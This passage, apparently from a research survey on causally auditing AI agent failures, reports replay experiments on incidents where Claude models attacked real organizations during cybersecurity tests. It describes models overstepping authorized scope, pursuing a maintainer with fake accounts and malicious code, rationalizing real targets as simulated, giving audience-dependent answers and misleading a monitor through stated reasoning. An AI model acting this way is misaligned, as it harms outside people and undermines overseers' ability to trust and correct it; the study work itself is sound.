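where Y(1) and Y(0) are the final outcomes with and without the intervention. This effect depends on what happens later in the run, so Sawarni and colleagues estimate it both with later interventions still random and with no later interventions. They also estimate the gain from a policy, such as reviewing every order cancellation and nothing else, compared with never reviewing.

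The version with random later interventions needs the fewest assumptions. A model predicts the outcome with the intervention ($m_1$) and without it ($m_0$). With A = 1 for an intervention and A = 0 for none, each decision then gets the score

$$m_1 - m_0 + 2A\,(Y - m_1) - 2(1-A)(Y - m_0)$$

The factor 2 is one divided by the probability of intervening, which is one half. For example, suppose the predicted chance of success is 0.7 with a review and 0.6 without. If the review takes place and the run succeeds, the score is 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7. A single score is very noisy, but the average over many decisions is correct because the probability of intervening is known. Poor predictions only make that average less precise.

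Estimating the effect without later interventions is harder because few runs have none. In a run with ten more decisions, the chance that none of them gets an intervention is about 1 in 1,000. Sawarni and colleagues therefore assume a formula for how the effect depends on the history, and a wrong formula can make the estimate wrong. They checked this approach on nine review policies by running each policy directly 456 times. For all nine, the confidence intervals from the direct and randomized runs overlapped, and for eight, the direct estimate fell within the interval from the randomized runs.

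The effects varied with the kind of decision. For an agent based on GPT-5 nano, reviewing order cancellations and item changes in τ-bench Retail increased task success, but the interval for payment changes included zero. For an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read-only calls had an average effect near zero, although reviewing requests for account details helped. In ToolSandbox, reviewing calls related to time and calculations raised GPT-5 nano's score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing the subset of these calls that construct a timestamp raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

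On ImpossibleBench, the harmful feedback had more effect when the agent was close to success. It increased rule violations by 5.7 percentage points (2.3 to 9.2) when at least 80% but not all of the tests passed, and by 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2) when fewer than half did. The increase was also larger with one attempt left (9.4 points) than after the first failure (3.3 points), but the intervals for these two estimates overlap.

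These intervals do not correct for multiple testing, and ToolSandbox alone had 49 groups. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming promising groups in a new experiment. They used fairly small models, and stronger ones may respond differently.

The resulting averages support general claims about prevention much more strongly than an observational log can, though they still cannot establish causation in one customer's case. Randomization also works without a copy of the past state, because it requires only control over the intervention and a record of when it occurred.

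### When nobody can repeat the run

Companies that use a model through a provider's servers often cannot reproduce its output exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such service. They could compare four pairs of responses, and none matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Shah notes that output from hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove random sampling. An auditor of such a model can compare how often an outcome occurs, but cannot compare single runs with the same random draws.

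The model may also have changed. If the provider has withdrawn the version involved in an incident or replaced it without notice, a replay shows only how the newer version behaves. A company needs to retest effects measured on one version before relying on them for the next.

Many environments cannot return to an earlier state. A sent email cannot be taken back, and an outside website may have changed since the incident. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones. Recorded tool results are only a partial substitute, because they cover the requests in the original run, and an agent that takes a different path will soon make others. Ordinary logs also usually lack the information needed to restore an earlier state. DoVer could not use the failed runs published with Who&When and had to rerun the tasks with checkpoints.

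Du and Chen tested Audita, their method for assigning degrees of responsibility, both with and without replay. For the replayable cases, they ran teams of agents on school math problems, using open models on their own servers so they could repeat runs exactly. They measured error as the total difference between the reported and true degrees of responsibility. A language model reading the transcript had an error of 0.589, while Audita had an error of 0.170, or 0.159 in a version without access to the correct answers.

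The advantage disappeared on the 184 static logs of Who&When, which nobody can rerun. A version of Audita that only read the logs identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the same language model with three ordinary prompts. It identified the right step in 32.1% of cases, within the prompts' range of 25.5% to 33.7%. Du and Chen conclude that their method does better only where they can test counterfactuals by running the system again.

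Replay is probably only part of the explanation. Audita also contains rules about each agent's duties, and the true degrees of responsibility in the math experiment took those duties into account. Without the rules, Audita's error in that experiment was 0.408, so less than half of its improvement over the language model came from the causal analysis alone. The static logs also came with human labels that name a single responsible agent and step, and Audita's degrees of responsibility are not meant to reproduce such labels.

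## Two incident investigations that tested explanations by replay

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has both the transcripts of its own incidents and the models involved, so it can replay the incidents, while outsiders can only read the transcripts. In 2026 it found that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. It first explained the incidents from the transcripts, then withdrew that explanation after replaying them.

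Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in tests that each gave a model a fictional target to attack and a hidden piece of information to find. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In their written reasoning, the models mostly treated the systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the prompt had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It blamed the test setup more than the models' alignment (how reliably they act as intended).

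The newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped once it recognized that its target was real. Anthropic gave this as one reason for "cautious optimism", but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

The explanation did not fit every transcript. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and in all four it continued after its reasoning eventually identified the system as real. A belief that the company was simulated therefore cannot explain why the model continued, though it may have assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise.

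In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blames biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify continuing) and recklessness (being willing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm). It also disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which it has not yet replayed.

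### Mythos 5 and the evidence that its targets were real

In these replays, the researchers edited what the model had read or written before a chosen action. For continuations of several turns, another Claude model simulated the tool results. A model also graded what the agent did. The earlier part of the transcript stayed in place, so some harmful continuations may have extended harmful behavior already there. Anthropic usually reports how long the continuations were but not how many it ran, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty of most rates.

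The most serious of the incidents involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from action 58, when it was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to a harmful plan. The researchers added details, such as certificate information, that pointed either to the real internet or to a simulation, then let the model continue for five turns.

At action 67, evidence that the target was real raised the share of continuations whose reasoning mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%. About 45% of continuations included actions outside the test environment, whichever evidence the model read. At action 58, between 74% and 89% included such actions, with no significant difference between conditions.

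The edited evidence is an instrument, like the server maintenance in an earlier example, if it affects the model's actions only through the model's view of its surroundings. It changed the written statements by 77 percentage points but barely changed the actions, so the estimated effect of the statements on the actions is close to zero. If the model had attacked because it believed its targets were simulated, we would expect fewer attacks when its reasoning allowed that they might be real. A strong tendency to finish the task could be a common cause of both the attacks and the claims that nothing was real.

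A weaker version of the July explanation remains possible, because a model can write that a target may be real and still treat it as probably simulated. When Anthropic inserted a line explicitly saying that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with the original plan, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So it responded to plain statements but discounted evidence that left any room for doubt.

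The experiments on Mythos 5 also left the prompt's false statement about internet access in place. Anthropic suggested in July that the models might have behaved differently if told in the prompt that they had internet access. The most direct way to find out would be to replay the test from the beginning with only the false statement corrected.

The same omission complicates another result. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had described about 1% as real and 72% as simulated, and had not addressed the question for the rest. The history of the run clearly changed how the model interpreted the results. Anthropic calls this bias, but the history included the company's assurance that there was no internet access, and trusting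 that assurance would have had a similar effect.

Another edit reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. Without a reminder, it never stopped in the replays. When the reminder was the last thing in its input, it stopped immediately 90% of the time. When one, two or three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, the rate fell to 55%, 45% and 40%. The round numbers would be consistent with only 20 continuations per figure. If that was the sample size, the drop from 90% to 40% is still clear, but the differences among the last three figures could be chance. Anthropic calls the pattern a "momentum effect" and also saw it in the other two incidents it replayed.

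None of the original prompts stated which systems were in scope, and in July Anthropic thought a clear statement would probably have kept the models off the internet. The replays support adding such a statement to prompts, but a sentence at the start of a run lasting many hours may have much less effect by the end.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the harmful plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the share was about 15%, and it later fell to nearly zero, although evidence that the systems were real kept accumulating.

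The answers also depended on the stated audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not see. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

An auditor who questioned the model only at action 70 would have concluded that it knew it might do harm, while one who questioned it only at action 1,000 would have concluded that it did not know this. Each answer shows how the model responds to a question at that point, but may not reflect what guided its actions.

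Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations, which sometimes contained signs of "this is real" while the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic considers this evidence weak because its tools can produce false readings.

Accepting the model's stated reasons can also disable a safeguard. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. With the model's reasoning included, the claim that everything was simulated misled the monitor too, and it flagged about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%.

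### Opus 4.7 and authorization

For Opus 4.7, the researchers compared evidence that the company was real with evidence that the model had no permission to access its systems.

| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Went further, such as changing data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record of a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
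| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 continuations per condition. If that number is right, the notice lowered the total by 46 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 28 to 64.

The registration record made no difference, which is unsurprising since the model's reasoning already described the company as real. Anthropic infers from the other two rows that the model acted because it believed it was authorized. That is plausible, but a visible prohibition can stop an agent whatever it assumed before. In the replays, the model's reasoning raised ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time. When researchers asked directly, the model claimed authorization in 75% of answers, but it always conceded that it had none when they then asked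 who had granted it. It may not have considered whether it was authorized until the researchers asked.

### A decision to stop that rarely recurred

The internal research model had ended its attack after identifying a real company in its reasoning. Anthropic restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten further actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of the continuations. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, it never backed off. The real name therefore contributed to the decision to stop, but stopping, the outcome that had encouraged Anthropic in July, was unusual.

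It is harder to say how long the attack would otherwise have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 actions about 94% of the time. But if the model tends to keep attacking in continuations where it doesn't stop early, the attack could last indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

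The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning. When they wrote that the situation was real, the model stopped every time, and when they wrote that it was simulated, the model never stopped. With a neutral opening, which is the right baseline, it stopped in 14% of continuations. So a statement in this model's reasoning did influence its action, at least when a researcher had put it there. This doesn't contradict the Mythos 5 result, because those experiments changed the evidence instead of writing the conclusion into the model's reasoning.

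Another replay tested a remedy. The model had begun looking for other targets after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic added an instruction that allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns in every continuation that restarted from the shutdown, but within ten turns in only 40% of those that restarted from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real. The lack of this option probably contributed to the incident, and the option seems to work best if the model has it early.

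### The UK institute's edited summaries

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was running a cybersecurity test when Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, so an accidental connection can't explain the incident.

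*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) summarizes the investigation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in detail. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so the software periodically has the model summarize its work and continue from the summary. The researchers produced such a summary at the point in the run just before the model submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications. Some suggested, and others stated, that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The model then resumed its task for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

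With all 16 clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays, so the clarifications did not reduce the rate. Preparing an attack also counted as continuing. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays (95% interval about 3% to 31%).

The researchers separately asked the model about the maintainer, using the same edited summaries. With about four clarifications, it began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models also frequently attacked under conditions in which they gave such answers. This comparison depends on how the question is worded. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

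When Mythos 5 did call the maintainer simulated, its reasons were often poor. It frequently cited a configuration file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless reasoning alone would presumably produce some errors in the other direction, so the pattern supports their view that the conclusion was shaping the argument.

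A single plain statement of reality stopped Mythos 5 from pursuing its plan in Anthropic's replays, while 16 clarifications had no effect in the institute's. The incidents were different, but timing may matter more. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, whereas the institute's clarifications were in a summary that could be followed by up to 50 turns of activity. The scope reminder quickly lost its effect, so we would expect the clarifications to lose theirs too. Another possible explanation is that the institute's summary still contained the model's earlier plan. Neither team has tested these explanations.

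In both investigations, explicit limits changed behavior much more than indirect evidence about the target did. This was true of the operator's note to Opus 4.7, the scope reminder to Mythos 5 and the institute's instruction not to attack. The investigations were not fully independent, because the two organizations shared and discussed their findings while they worked.

### Simulations that models recognize

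Anthropic also built new simulated tests to measure how often its models behaved this way from a fresh start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Every time a model took such an action, it treated the systems or the people involved as fake in its reasoning.

The conclusion that the environment was a simulation was wrong in the original incidents but is correct in a reproduction. A high rate could therefore come from a model that explains away evidence that its environment is real, or from one that recognizes a simulation. The model that ran the tests was also trying to provoke misbehavior, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. For these reasons, the company is cautious about the absolute rates and the exact ranking of its models.

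Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning calls its environment simulated. They point out that models also make this claim outside simulations, citing an OpenAI figure of 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Both positions seem right to us. A model that does harm whenever it thinks its environment is simulated is unsafe if it can't reliably tell. However, the rate of harm in a simulation does not predict the rate in real use.

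Awareness of testing can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the institute's replays, but its reasoning showed more awareness that the task might be an alignment test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it recognized the simulation too often. Replay may become less informative as models get better at recognizing it.

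### The search for a cause in training

Because a replay keeps the model's weights fixed, it can show how Mythos 5 responds to evidence but not why training produced that behavior. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes. The rate did not rise as training went on, which counts against the idea that training directly rewarded such reasoning.

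Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for accepting failure. This version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (least) to 10 (most), compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have removed such tasks from the released model's training and thinks their absence probably contributed to its behavior. The experiment suggests that these tasks reduce biased reasoning, but it compares only one model of each kind and does not show where the bias came from.

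Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. They call their evidence relatively indirect because they had no information about how the models were trained.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, is independently investigating Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic had agreed to the investigation by September, initially for eight weeks and with access to transcripts and employees. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published a report on the incidents. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a related subject, but it is based solely on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so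 anyone can check Anthropic's reading of that incident, but repeating the replays also requires access to the model.
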